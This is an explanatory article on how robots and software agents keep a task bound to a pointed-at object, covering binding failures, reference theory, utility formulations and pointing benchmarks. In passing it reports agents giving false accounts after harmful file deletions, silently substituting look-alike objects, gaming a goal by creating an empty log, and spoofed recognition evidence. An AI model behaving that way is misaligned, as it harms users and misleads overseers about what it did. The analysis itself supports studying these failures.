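# Goals Specified by Pointing at an Object, and How the Link to the Object Fails

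## Goals given by pointing, and how the link to the object can fail

A pointed goal is a goal about one particular object, the referent, which someone picks out with a gesture, a word or a name instead of describing the desired outcome in full. "Follow that car", "delete that volume" and "fetch this cup" are pointed goals. An agent, whether a robot or a program that acts for a user, has to maintain a link, called the binding, between its task and the object it takes to be the referent. The agent does what the person wanted only while the binding connects the task to the actual referent.

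Suppose a person stands three metres from a table that holds two similar cups, 20 cm apart. The person points at one and tells a robot, "fetch this cup." The other cup is a distractor, an object so similar to the referent that the robot could confuse the two.

People give tasks by pointing because it takes little effort. To distinguish the two cups in words, the speaker would have to mention a chip in the rim or a position on the table, and may not have noticed either. In the experiment in *Using Pointing and Describing to Achieve Joint Focus of Attention in Dialogue*, pairs of people identified targets in arrays at five distances. The nearer the array, the more they pointed and the less they said, and they mainly left out descriptions of the target's location. People also point at things that are hard to describe. *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*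 cites a star in the night sky and an animal hidden in a landscape, and notes that first attempts to point out such things often fail.

The listener has to supply what the speaker left out. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) recalls Wittgenstein's exercise of pointing to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. The gesture is much the same each time, but the referent changes. In *Targeting in Language* (2020), the linguist Talmy argues that a listener always needs at least two cues to find what a speaker means, and combines them to rule out the alternatives. In the running example, the words "this" and "cup" fit both cups, so the listener has to rely almost entirely on the pointing finger to tell them apart.

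A pointing finger may not be precise enough to pick out one of two nearby cups. In *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2019) showed people animations of a robot arm pointing somewhere between two mugs. Viewers tended to call the gesture ambiguous when the mugs' distances from the indicated spot differed by less than about 10 cm. With larger differences, they increasingly chose the nearer mug. If two cups are 20 cm apart, a finger aimed squarely at one leaves a difference of 20 cm, which is clear enough. But if the line of the finger lands 5 cm towards the other cup, the distances become 5 and 15 cm, which is at the edge of ambiguity. At three metres, an error of about one degree is enough to cause that 5 cm shift. The threshold comes from simulated scenes on a screen, so this calculation is rough, but the margin is clearly small.

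### What the agent has to do

Between the gesture and the delivered cup lie six steps.

1. Fix what counts as the same object. A cup that someone has washed is still this cup. An identical cup from the cupboard is not, though the person might be just as happy with it. (Philosophers call the reading "this very cup" *de re* and the reading "whatever fits the description" *de dicto*.)
2. Resolve the reference, that is, work out which cup the person meant. Connecting the words of the instruction to objects in the camera image is called grounding.
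3. Track the cup while it stays in view, although its image grows and shifts as the robot approaches.
4. Recognise the cup again after a gap, for instance when the robot's own arm has blocked the camera. This is re-identification: deciding whether an object seen now is the same individual as one seen earlier.
5. Act on it. The robot's movements have to depend on the binding. A robot can store the right answer and still reach for the place where cups usually stand.
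6. Notice when any of this has gone wrong, and then look again, ask or stop.

A program that works on files goes through the same steps. Tracking can fail there too, although it looks easier because a file has a stable path. Two folders can hold files with the same name, and the path that held one file in the morning can hold another by the afternoon.

Current robots do much of this work with two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text, so it can answer the question "which cup is the person pointing at?" with "the left one". A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. *Physical AI* (2026) also stresses this difference in output. Developers usually make a VLA by training a finished VLM further on robot data, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action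 Models* (2026), which traces the term "VLA" to a 2023 system called RT-2. Some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, are instead general models that control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

According to the same survey, most VLAs receive only the current camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and keep no record of earlier moments. Once the person lowers their arm, nothing in such a model's input shows which of the two cups they meant, so another component must have recorded it.

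### How the binding fails

In wrong resolution, the binding starts on the wrong object. The person means the right cup, but the robot selects the left one and acts on that cup from then on. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes this failure in a system that has to find a user's own cup among others. A detector proposes cup-like regions, and a second stage compares each region with the user's cup. Sometimes a distractor scores higher than the real cup, so the system highlights the distractor in the image and the robot goes to it. In a variant of this failure, the system selects the user's cup in one camera's view and a distractor in another's.

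With files, the most common failure is probably a name that fits two of them. A name can also resolve to something nobody intended. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde on the command line stands for that directory.

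In drift, the binding gradually moves off the referent, with no single moment of error. Suppose the robot follows the cup by keeping a box around it in the image and updating the box many times a second. If a hand passes in front and the cups appear to touch, the box can take in a little of the second cup, then more, until it contains only the second cup. A writing agent can drift too. It might save a copy of the user's report, edit the copy, copy that, and summarise its own notes along the way. Each step looks reasonable, but after thirty steps the agent is improving a document the user never asked about.

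An identity switch is a sudden jump to another object. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *World Action Agent*, involving a simulated robot controlled by a VLM. The task named a patterned bowl on a cabinet, but the agent lost track of it. By its 22nd decision it was approaching a different bowl, on the stove, and by its 41st it was trying to grasp a ramekin. This is one of three failed episodes they chose to describe from a 200-episode evaluation, so it illustrates how a switch unfolds but can't tell us how often one occurs. The equivalent for a file is an agent that loses its place after an error, lists the folders again and resumes work on a different "notes.txt" in a neighbouring folder.

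In a swap, unlike these failures, the world changes but the agent's record does not. For example, someone tidies the table while the robot is turning round, and the other cup ends up where the referent was. Or another program writes a new file to the same path after the agent has checked the old file but before the agent deletes it. A swap can happen without anyone intending harm. In a spoof, someone deliberately fakes the evidence the agent uses to recognise the referent, for example by putting the same sticker on the second cup or giving a malicious file the name and header the agent expects.

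In the last failure, the object is missing and the agent substitutes another without saying so. If someone has taken the intended cup away and one cup remains, the robot brings that one. Likewise, an agent told to delete certain virtual machines may delete others if it finds none with those names. Before substituting anything, the agent fails to notice that the object is missing, and this failure can be complete. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene in which a VLA had learnt to pick it up, and the robot arm still went through the grasp where the bottle usually stood.

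*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents by giving them a link to a document or data page and making that page unreachable. In one version of each task, no legitimate copy existed anywhere, and agents could find at most look-alikes with a similar title or topic. The right response was to decline to answer and correctly name the obstacle. Averaged over 13 models, agents did so 58% of the time, with a range from 19% to 88%. The failures included cases where an agent declined but misdiagnosed the obstacle, but using a look-alike in place of the original was one of the main faults the paper reports.

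### Why the agent does not notice

An agent normally checks its work against its own binding. The robot checks that the gripper closed on the target, that the target rose with it, and that the target reached the person's hand. If the robot has wrongly bound "target" to the left cup, all three checks still pass, because they test only what happened to that cup, and the robot reports success. Similarly, a delete command that finishes without an error confirms that the file with that name is gone, but not that it was the file the user meant.

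Good performance on the ordinary task does not prove that there is a binding at all, because a memorised routine produces the same result as a working reference when the usual object is in its usual place. *LIBERO-PRO* also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still made nearly the same movements, picking up the salad dressing and moving to place it in the basket.

The environment can also hide the error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial data service with a filter for company size. The query returned 28,417 results when the range was in the correct format. When a hyphen replaced the comma, it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter. The service had evidently dropped the condition and answered a broader question, and it sent the same success code each time. Web pages cause similar trouble, since an error page or a substitute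 page can arrive with a success code, and an agent that reads only the code will miss the problem. Checking the content often reveals it. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), a combination of lightweight checks caught 86% of the unusable responses, with a false-alarm rate near 5%.

Zhong and colleagues looked at incidents and demonstrated attacks in which they could tell how the agent reacted after a harmful action. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of these cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The percentages do not measure binding errors, because the cases are complaints that people chose to publish and many involve no confusion about the object. They do suggest that an agent's own report is weak evidence about what it acted on.

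### Binding errors, skill errors and value errors

The robot makes a skill error if it reaches for the correct cup and drops it. It makes a binding error if it fetches the wrong cup, even if it spills nothing. It makes a value error if it has identified the right cup and could fetch it, but does not because it is not trying to help.

Some robotics researchers now score failed grasps separately from attempts on the wrong object. The grading instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) have one label for failing to grasp the correct object and another for failing to grasp the wrong one. A robot counts as having tried to grasp another object if its gripper touches it. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also lists bad grasps separately from valid movements towards the wrong object.

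How often the link to the object fails depends on the setting. In one test in *APT* (2026), a VLA called π0.5 failed all 20 attempts at a chain of tasks, and none of the failures was physical. In 12 it did the wrong subtask or switched subtasks at the wrong time, and in 8 it got the target named in the instruction wrong. For coding agents, *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that only 11.3% of confirmed false claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. Mostly the agents named the right function or file but were mistaken about how it behaved. This is probably because an agent can look up everything in a code repository by name, which a robot can't do with a cup on a table.

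The distinction matters because retrying a grasp doesn't help a robot that is reaching for the wrong object. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that monitors a VLA and diagnoses its failures. It checks the binding first and, if that looks wrong, searches for the target again. If the binding looks right but the grasp has stalled, it keeps the target and helps with the movement. On a set of simulated tasks with objects moved from their usual places, the VLA never succeeded alone but succeeded 93.4% of the time with the controller. That figure combines both remedies, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the binding.

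Value errors need a different remedy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a mistake as a harmful output that the AI system did not know would lead to harm its developer did not intend. Most harmful binding errors are mistakes in this sense, and the paper's proposed remedy is largely to make systems more capable. That should help when a box drifts from one cup to the other. It helps less when the person pointed halfway between the cups, because only the person knows which one they meant, and the robot has to ask. *Towards Complex Language in Partially Observed Environments* (Tellex, 2020) describes a robot that does this. It hands over an object at once when words and gesture leave little doubt, but when similar objects lie side by side, it indicates one and asks, "This one?" Asking is harder when what a person values exists only as a variable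 in their own model of the world, a difficulty that alignment researchers call the pointers problem.

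## Deciding what the pointing fixes: this object, any such object, or whatever fills the role

Even if the robot has identified the right cup, what the person wants may still be unclear, because "fetch this cup" has at least three readings. On the individual reading, the person wants this very cup, perhaps because it was a present. On the kind reading, they want a cup like this one, and its twin in the cupboard would do as well. On the role reading, they want whichever cup is in a certain position, such as at their place at the table. All three readings lead to the same action until someone moves, breaks or replaces the cup.

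### Why the gesture does not settle the matter

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at its parts and its present stage. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" doesn't help either, because the linguist would first have to know what the speaker counts as "the same".

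*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts that Quine thought the linguist chooses "rabbit" because of a working maxim that short words probably refer to whole, lasting objects that move as one against their background. Quine denied that this maxim, though psychologically plausible, gives the choice an objective basis. The English word "same" is also ambiguous. If the robot asks "do you want the same cup?" and the person says yes, the robot still can't tell whether they want that particular cup or any cup of that design, since two people who each own a cup of one design can say they have the same cup.

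A similar difficulty affects causal theories of reference, which hold that a name refers to an object because a chain of uses leads back to someone's contact with it. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, explains the difficulty with the philosopher Michael Devitt's favourite example, a cat named Nana. The person who names Nana may see only her head as she peers round a corner, so the theory must explain why the name refers to the whole cat and not to the visible part or to the cat at that moment. Words for kinds are harder still, because a horse is also a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet. Something has to make it true that the speaker names the animal as a horse, and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". In the same way, someone who points at a cup also points at its handle, its design and the cup as it is this morning.

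Devitt and Sterelny proposed that the namer must also think of the object under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". This concedes something to the rival theory that descriptions determine reference. Sterelny had earlier relied on the namer's ability to recognise things of the right kind, but Richard Miller objected that anyone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. Miller's answer was that the animal gives the namer this ability because it is a kangaroo. Jutronić replies that the animal is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, and that Miller has not explained which of these kinds the name attaches to. *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (2021) argues that the problem is an illusion, partly because people seem able to refer to things even when they are ignorant or mistaken about them.

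Miller's objection applies to trained recognisers, whoever is right about names. A detector trained on fifty photographs of one cup may have learnt to recognise that cup, its design, or anything white on that tablecloth. Its score on similar photographs could be perfect in all three cases. To find out which, a developer has to show it the cup on another cloth, and an identical cup beside it. Devitt and Sterelny's proposal is easy to adopt in an agent, which can store a category such as "the whole cup" with each pointing gesture, along with its position in the image.

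One reply to Quine is that the listener has more to go on than the pointing gesture. In Talmy's account of shared attention, the speaker's words also narrow the options. If a host points at the corner of a table and tells a guest to put a glass "right there", the word "there" indicates a place, so the guest ignores the wine bottle standing a foot behind the corner. In another of his examples, a customer in a pet shop with one parrot says, "That's the kind of parrot I like." The clerk easily finds the parrot, but the customer has expressed a liking for a kind. If this had been an order, that bird would have been one of several that could fill it.

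David Lewis gave a different reply in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He argued that some candidates are more natural than others because they match real divisions in the world, and that words and thoughts are more likely to be about the natural ones. A whole cup is more natural than a cup-until-noon or a cup-minus-its-handle. That rules out the strange candidates, but an individual cup and a kind of cup are both ordinary things to want. Neither shared attention nor naturalness determines which one a person wants, so the answer must depend on the person's purpose.

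### What stays fixed after the gesture

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*, "I" and "today" refer automatically, whereas "this" and "that" need a gesture or a special intention. David Kaplan argues in *Demonstratives* that the gesture and the referent's appearance only determine what a statement is about. He imagines pointing at Paul and saying, "He now lives in Princeton, New Jersey." If Paul and Charles had disguised themselves as each other and swapped places, the same gesture would have picked out Charles. But the statement Kaplan actually made is about Paul, so whether it would be true in the imagined situation depends on where Paul lives, however he is disguised.

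On the individual reading, an agent should therefore identify the object once, when it receives the instruction, and store the result. If it stores the description "the cup to the left of the jug" and looks again on arrival, it may take the wrong cup if someone has moved the jug. Words like "today" should also be resolved when the instruction arrives. Kaplan quotes Frege's remark that to express tomorrow what one said today with the word "today", one has to say "yesterday". An agent that receives "delete today's log" at ten to midnight and acts twenty minutes later will delete the wrong log unless it has already replaced "today" with a date.

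The object a person points at may also differ from the one they have in mind. Reimer (1992) discusses a case of Kaplan's in which he points, without looking, at the place where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to hang, and says that it shows one of the century's greatest philosophers. Someone has replaced the picture with one of Spiro Agnew, the American politician. Intuitively, Kaplan has said something about Agnew's picture. *Proximal intentions intentionalism* reports a common reply, that the speaker intends to refer to both pictures, because he believes they are one. If he had said "pack that picture", the robot would have had two pictures to choose between, and he would probably not have wanted it to pack Agnew's.

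Once an object has a name, a task can refer to it after the pointing has ended. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, describes an initial "baptism", in which someone names an object by pointing at it or describing it. Each later user must intend the name to refer to the same thing as the person they learnt it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain of reference. A name can still refer to an object that lacks the features people first used to identify it. "Hesperus" was first used for a body seen in the evening sky, which is Venus, but Venus would still have been Hesperus if nobody had ever seen it in the evening. Similarly, "the March backup" can remain the name of a volume after someone has moved it or changed its label. When one program hands a task to another, it should pass on the volume's identifier, because a new description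 may fit something else by then.

People had to discover by observation that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are the same planet. An agent can likewise fail to know that two names it uses refer to the same thing. If a user asks it to keep /data and wipe /archive, and both paths lead to the same disk, the agent can resolve each path correctly and still erase what it was supposed to keep.

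A name can also change its referent, even though the original naming can't be changed, and the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on historical causal theories lists this among the things such theories must explain. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. Suppose a team has talked about "the test server" for six years and replaced the machine in the second year. Nearly everything the agent has stored under that name comes from the new machine, so on Evans's view the name now refers to that machine, which is surely what the team means. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, objects that Evans's view gives unintuitive results when the information comes from an incorrect source, as it might after a mix-up in the agent's records.

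Evans also argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a person must be able to keep track of a perceived object over time to think of it as "that one". A single photograph records only the cup's appearance, which the twin cup shares. To keep its goal bound to this cup, the robot has to keep watching it or have some other way to connect what it sees now with what it saw before.

Descriptions can work either way. Keith Donnellan, in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, distinguished two uses of a phrase such as "Smith's murderer". deRosset's handout *Donnellan* (2024) quotes his definitions. A speaker who uses the phrase attributively is talking about whoever murdered Smith. A speaker who uses it referentially has someone in mind, say Jones in the dock, and uses the phrase to help the audience pick him out. The remark is then about Jones even if he is innocent. "Bring me the clean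 cup" has the same two uses. If the speaker is looking at a particular cup that turns out to have a stain, the referential use still calls for that cup, while the attributive use calls for one that is clean.

*Donnellan's Referential-Attributive Distinction à la Russell* expresses the difference as one of scope. In "Keith asserted that Smith's murderer is insane", the description can be part of what Keith asserted, or it can stand outside and identify the person he was talking about. The problem with the second reading is that anyone who reports Keith's assertion in those words also agrees that the person is the murderer. An agent's records can have the same problem. If the user calls cup 7 clean and the agent records it as "the clean cup", the agent will treat that claim as fact in every later step, even if the user was mistaken. Recording it as "cup 7, which the user called clean" avoids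 this.

### Two utility functions

The philosophers' distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* becomes precise if the goal is written as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. Let *w* be a complete history of the world up to the moment when someone judges the task. Let *u(x, w)* be the score for what happens to object *x* in that history, for example 1 if *x* ends up in the person's hand and 0 if it does not. The *de re* goal is

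$$U_{\text{re}}(w) = u(r, w)$$

where *r* is the referent, which the agent determined when it received the instruction. The *de dicto* goal is

$$U_{\text{dicto}}(w) = u(D(w), w)$$

where *D(w)* is whatever satisfies the description in history *w* at the time of evaluation. The only difference is that *D* depends on *w* and *r* does not. If the original cup breaks and the robot delivers its twin, the first function gives 0. The second gives 1 if the description is "a cup of this design".

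The kind and role readings are both *de dicto*. For a kind, several objects can satisfy the description, and the best one determines the score. For a role, normally only one object fits the description at a time, so the task-giver has to say which time counts. "The cup nearest the sink" may be one cup when the person speaks and another when the robot arrives.

The *de dicto* function also lets an agent succeed by changing which object fits the description. An agent that has to keep the cup on a desk clean can wash it or swap it for a clean one, and in an office canteen either is fine. But if the goal is "no errors in the current log file", an agent can meet it by starting a new, empty log, even though the user wanted the program repaired.

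The *de re* function rules out such substitutions in theory, but it is harder to build. The agent can recognise *r* only through a test, perhaps with an anchor, a stored record that ties a symbol to the latest perceptions of one object. If the developers reward the agent whenever the test passes, its effective goal is *de dicto*, with the description "whatever passes the test". The agent's model of the world must also contain *r*, which raises a further problem if the whole model changes.

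### A program that tracks roles

The role reading is right for some tasks, and it can make an agent much simpler. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program that plays the video game Pengo without an explicit model of its world. The player controls a penguin among ice cubes and bees. The bees kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking ice cubes at it, and the penguin can kick ice cubes at them.

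Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, explains that Pengi uses what he calls deictic representation. It represents things by their relation to the player and their part in what the player is doing, as in "the bee I am attacking" or "the ice cube I am kicking". A conventional program of the time would have given every bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and updated a record for each. If Pengi attacks BEE-34 at one moment and BEE-35 the next, it does not distinguish the two cases. "The bee chasing me" would work the same way. If one bee gave up and another took over, the phrase would refer to the new bee and the program would not register the change. This suits a penguin that is trying to survive, because one chasing bee is as dangerous as another. Cars with adaptive cruise control also follow whichever vehicle is ahead. A detective who says "follow that car" means that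 particular car, so such a system would follow the wrong one if another car overtook and pulled in ahead.

Critics asked Agre what Pengi would do if one particular bee were especially dangerous. He answered that human players find it next to impossible to keep track of one arbitrary monster, and that things people can't tell apart tend to be interchangeable. When such things aren't interchangeable, people mark the object or put it in a special place. This answer works well for bees, but less well for two identical cups when one was a present, because the owner cares about a difference the robot can't see, and somebody has to mark the cup.

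Agre also describes a failure that comes from thinking in roles. Sitting outside a café, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down in the wind. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper started to blow away. The mug had two roles, "my cup" and "my paperweight", and he had acted on the first without connecting it to the second.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes a related program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks spelling "fruitcake". His example has 45 blocks, which allow about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements, but Blockhead's central circuit has only 152 logic gates because it represents few distinctions. When it needs an "e", any block with that letter will do, which is the kind reading. When something is on top of the chosen block, it clears away whatever is there, which is the role reading. But while it clears the stack, it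 needs a temporary binding to the individual block it chose, which it maintains with a visual marker, a pointer to a place in the image.

### What counts as the same object

On the individual reading, the task-giver also has to decide which changes the object can survive. Philosophers call the rules that settle this persistence conditions. In the best-known puzzle about them, the Ship of Theseus, the owners replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain, and someone then builds a second ship from the old planks. The question is whether the original ship is the one with the continuous history or the one with the original material.

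An agent only needs to know which answer to the puzzle suits the task. A museum that says "bring us that ship" probably wants the old planks, while a ferry company wants the ship that has been sailing its route. For the cup, replacing the handle may be acceptable, but replacing the body may not.

Files often raise the same question. Many text editors save a document by writing a new file and giving it the old file's name. To the user this is the same document, but to a program that tracks files by the file system's internal identifier, the old file is gone. The binding should survive this kind of save if the user wants the agent to keep improving a report, but not if the task is to preserve a file as evidence.

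The table compares the instructions "fetch this very cup" (individual), "fetch a cup of this design" (kind) and "fetch the cup at my place at the table" (role, filled by whichever cup is there when the robot arrives).

| If the cup is… | Individual | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Find it and fetch it from its new place. | Fetch it, or any match that is easier to reach. | If it has left the person's place, fetch the cup that is there now. |
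| Altered or repaired | Fetch it if the change is within the persistence conditions, and mention the change. | Fetch it if it still matches. Otherwise find one that does. | Fetch it. Its condition does not matter. |
| Destroyed | Report the loss and bring no substitute. | Fetch another of the same design. | Fetch its successor if someone has set one there. Otherwise report that the place is empty. |
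| Copied | Fetch the original. | Fetch either. | Fetch whichever one is at the person's place. |
| Replaced by a lookalike | Leave the lookalike and search for the original. | Accept it if it matches in the ways that matter to the person. | Accept it. |

A single arrangement of cups can show which reading a robot follows. The original cup is on a high shelf, an identical one is on a counter near the robot, and a completely different one is at the person's place. A robot following the individual reading should go to the shelf, and one following the role reading should go to the person's place. A robot following the kind reading should go to the counter if it prefers the easiest match.

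### What the task-giver should write down

The verb often suggests a sensible default. "Delete", "return" and "repair" usually concern an individual, "buy" and "fetch me a" usually concern a kind, and standing orders such as "keep the front door locked" often concern a role. Where a mistake would be costly and the instruction leaves the reading open, the agent should ask. A task-giver can avoid most such questions with five short entries:

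- the referent, with an identifier or distinguishing mark and the time of pointing;
- the reading: individual, kind or role;
- the changes an individual can survive, the features a kind must share, or the definition of the role and the time at which to apply it;
- whether the agent may succeed by changing which object fits the description;
- what to do if nothing fits, or if several things do.

For the cup, this might read, "Bring the blue cup I pointed at on the table at 10:02. Washing it or gluing the handle is fine. Don't bring another. If it's broken, keep the pieces and tell me." For the volume, it might read, "Delete the volume that has this ID now, even if someone renames it later. If the ID no longer exists, delete nothing."

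## Working out which object the person meant

The robot can only estimate which of the two cups the person meant. The gesture, the words, the scene and the earlier conversation may each favour one cup over the other. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine this evidence into a single probability for each cup.

### Combining the evidence

Let *x* be a candidate object, *g* the gesture, *w* the words, *s* the scene and *d* the earlier dialogue. Then

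$$P(x \mid g, w, s, d) \propto P(g \mid x)\,P(w \mid x, s)\,P(x \mid s, d)$$

The robot calculates the product on the right for every candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the probabilities add up to 1.

The first factor is the probability of seeing this gesture if the person meant *x*. Many systems estimate it from θ<sub>x</sub>, the angle between the line of the arm and the direction of the object, using a bell curve:

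$$P(g \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\theta_x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ is the typical pointing error, which developers can measure by recording people as they point at known objects.

The second factor is the probability that someone who meant *x* would use these words. Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, estimated it for 16 words from hand-written data and pilot studies. The words included "bull" because the speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "bowl" that way.

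The third factor covers which objects are present and which one the person probably wants, before the robot considers the new gesture and words. For a simulated kitchen with 70 items, Whitney and colleagues estimated this factor from the order of ingredients in 42,212 online recipes. Someone who has just asked for white bread, for example, may well want peanut butter next. With these estimates, their system identified the right ingredient 96% of the time. In a test with four objects on a real table and no recipes, the system was right about 91% of the time, and a robot using it handed over the correct item on the first attempt in 80% of trials.

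From where the person stands, the directions of the two cups differ by 3.8 degrees. Suppose the robot estimates that the arm points between them, 1 degree from cup A and 2.8 degrees from cup B. If σ is 5 degrees and neither cup was likelier beforehand, the gesture favours A by

$$\exp\left(\frac{2.8^2 - 1^2}{2 \times 5^2}\right) \approx 1.15 \text{ to } 1$$

That gives A a probability of 0.53. Suppose that A is blue, B is green, and the person says "blue". Allowing for slips of the tongue and mishearing, say the robot would hear "blue" 90% of the time if the person meant A and 10% of the time if they meant B. Hearing "blue" then multiplies the odds on A by 9, to about 10.3 to 1, which raises its probability to 0.91. If both cups were blue, hearing the word would leave the probability at 0.53.

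Even a ray straight through the middle of A would favour it by only 1.3 to 1. For the gesture alone to give odds of 9 to 1, the person would have to aim squarely at A and either stand about a metre away or have the cups about 55 cm apart.

An error of five degrees is also optimistic. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, compared ways of estimating the pointing direction from images of people. Lines drawn through the wrist from the eye, nose, shoulder or elbow missed the target by 17 to 24 degrees on average. Combining several lines into a cone reduced the error to 14.4 degrees. If σ is that large, the ray in the example favours A by only 1.02 to 1. The gesture may still show which table the person means, but the robot needs words to choose between the cups.

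Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent once the object is known. This ignores the connection between a word like "that" and the gesture that goes with it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Successive camera frames are not independent either. Whitney and colleagues' system updated its estimate 14 times a second. If a robot with σ at 5 degrees treated each frame as independent evidence, an arm held still for one second would raise the probability of A from 0.53 to 0.87, although the extra frames added no new information. Whitney and colleagues set σ at 57 degrees to keep a swinging arm from distorting the estimate, which also limits the false confidence from repeated frames.

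The result of 0.91 is only as reliable as the 90% and 10% used to calculate it. *INVIGORATE* (2021) describes a robot that gets such probabilities from neural networks. The paper states that the method cannot fully correct the networks' systematic errors, and suggests calibration, which means adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right.

### How earlier systems did it

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. It had an exact record of every block's shape, colour and position, so it had no camera errors. The program could work out what "it" referred to, and if the user mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not understand which one they meant.

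In Richard Bolt's "Put-That-There" (1980), the user sat in front of a wall-sized screen and moved coloured shapes by speaking and pointing. A sensor on the wrist showed where the user was pointing. The system matched each word to where the user was pointing when they said it, so "that" and the later "there" could have different referents.

By 2011, researchers were working with real machines and unrestricted language. To collect commands for a robotic forklift, Tellex and her collaborators showed people clips of it at work and asked them how they would request each action. The 50 to 100 commands they gathered for one clip were all different, so a fixed list of phrases could not have covered them.

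Tellex and colleagues' Generalized Grounding Graphs (2011) dealt with this by splitting a command into phrases. In "put the pallet on the truck", the phrases "the pallet" and "the truck" refer to objects, "on the truck" refers to a place, and the whole command refers to an action. For each phrase, a model trained on labelled commands estimates the probability that the phrase matches a proposed object, place or action. The estimate for "on the truck" also depends on which truck the system has proposed for "the truck". The system multiplies the estimates and searches for the combination with the highest product:

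$$\prod_i P(\text{phrase } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase } i, \text{ its proposed referents})$$

Because the system learns about phrases, it can interpret a command that nobody has given before.

### Models that point

Many current systems leave most of this work to a VLM, which takes an image and a phrase and returns a point on the object or a box around it. Software then converts the result into movement. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), for example, uses one set of motion rules to turn predicted points into robot actions for several tasks.

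Most VLMs write the point's coordinates as text. In *MolmoPoint*, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) had their model select part of the image instead. It scores regions of 28 by 28 pixels against the phrase and picks the best, then picks a quarter of that region, then one of nine positions inside the quarter. The final point is accurate to about five pixels. The model can also select "no more points", so it doesn't have to choose a region when none scores well.

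Clark and colleagues report these scores on Point-Bench, a test of pointing in photographs:

| | Overall (%) | Spatial questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.1 | 83.6 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 70.3 |

Google has since released two newer versions of its robotics model. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that version 1.6 points significantly better than version 1.5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) followed in July. So the gap to human performance has probably narrowed.

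Models' scores depend heavily on the kind of description. *RoboPIN* (2026) compares models on RoboRefit, which uses descriptions of objects in cluttered scenes, and on RefSpatial, which uses more complicated spatial descriptions. Embodied-R1, a small model trained specifically for pointing, scored 85.6% on RoboRefit and 39.7% on RefSpatial. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 44.7% and 21.6%.

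These benchmarks test whether a model can mark what a written phrase describes, but not whether it can follow a person's finger, which also requires judging distance. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's depth estimates were off by 31 cm on average, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 93 cm. A model with errors that large would badly misplace two cups that are 20 cm apart, so a robot should measure depth with a sensor. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) observes that reports on models of this type mostly evaluate offline question answering, pointing and spatial skills. A high score therefore doesn't show how often a working robot would pick the right object.

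### Detecting candidates, then choosing

Another common design first uses a detector or segmentation model to find the candidates, then a VLM to choose one. In a version that He and colleagues tested, one model divides the image into numbered regions and GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, picks a number. This version chose correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 62.4% for Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for a phrase directly. When asked for "the sign on the wall", Grounding DINO chose a sign lower than the correct one.

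The two-stage version was slower, and it was better on only some kinds of phrase. When descriptions gave only a location, it scored 95.7% and the detector scored 57.7%. When they also gave a feature such as colour, it scored 81.8% and the detector scored 95.6%. Adding detail to an instruction therefore doesn't always help. The VLM also can't choose an object that the first stage missed.

### Relations, viewpoints and earlier remarks

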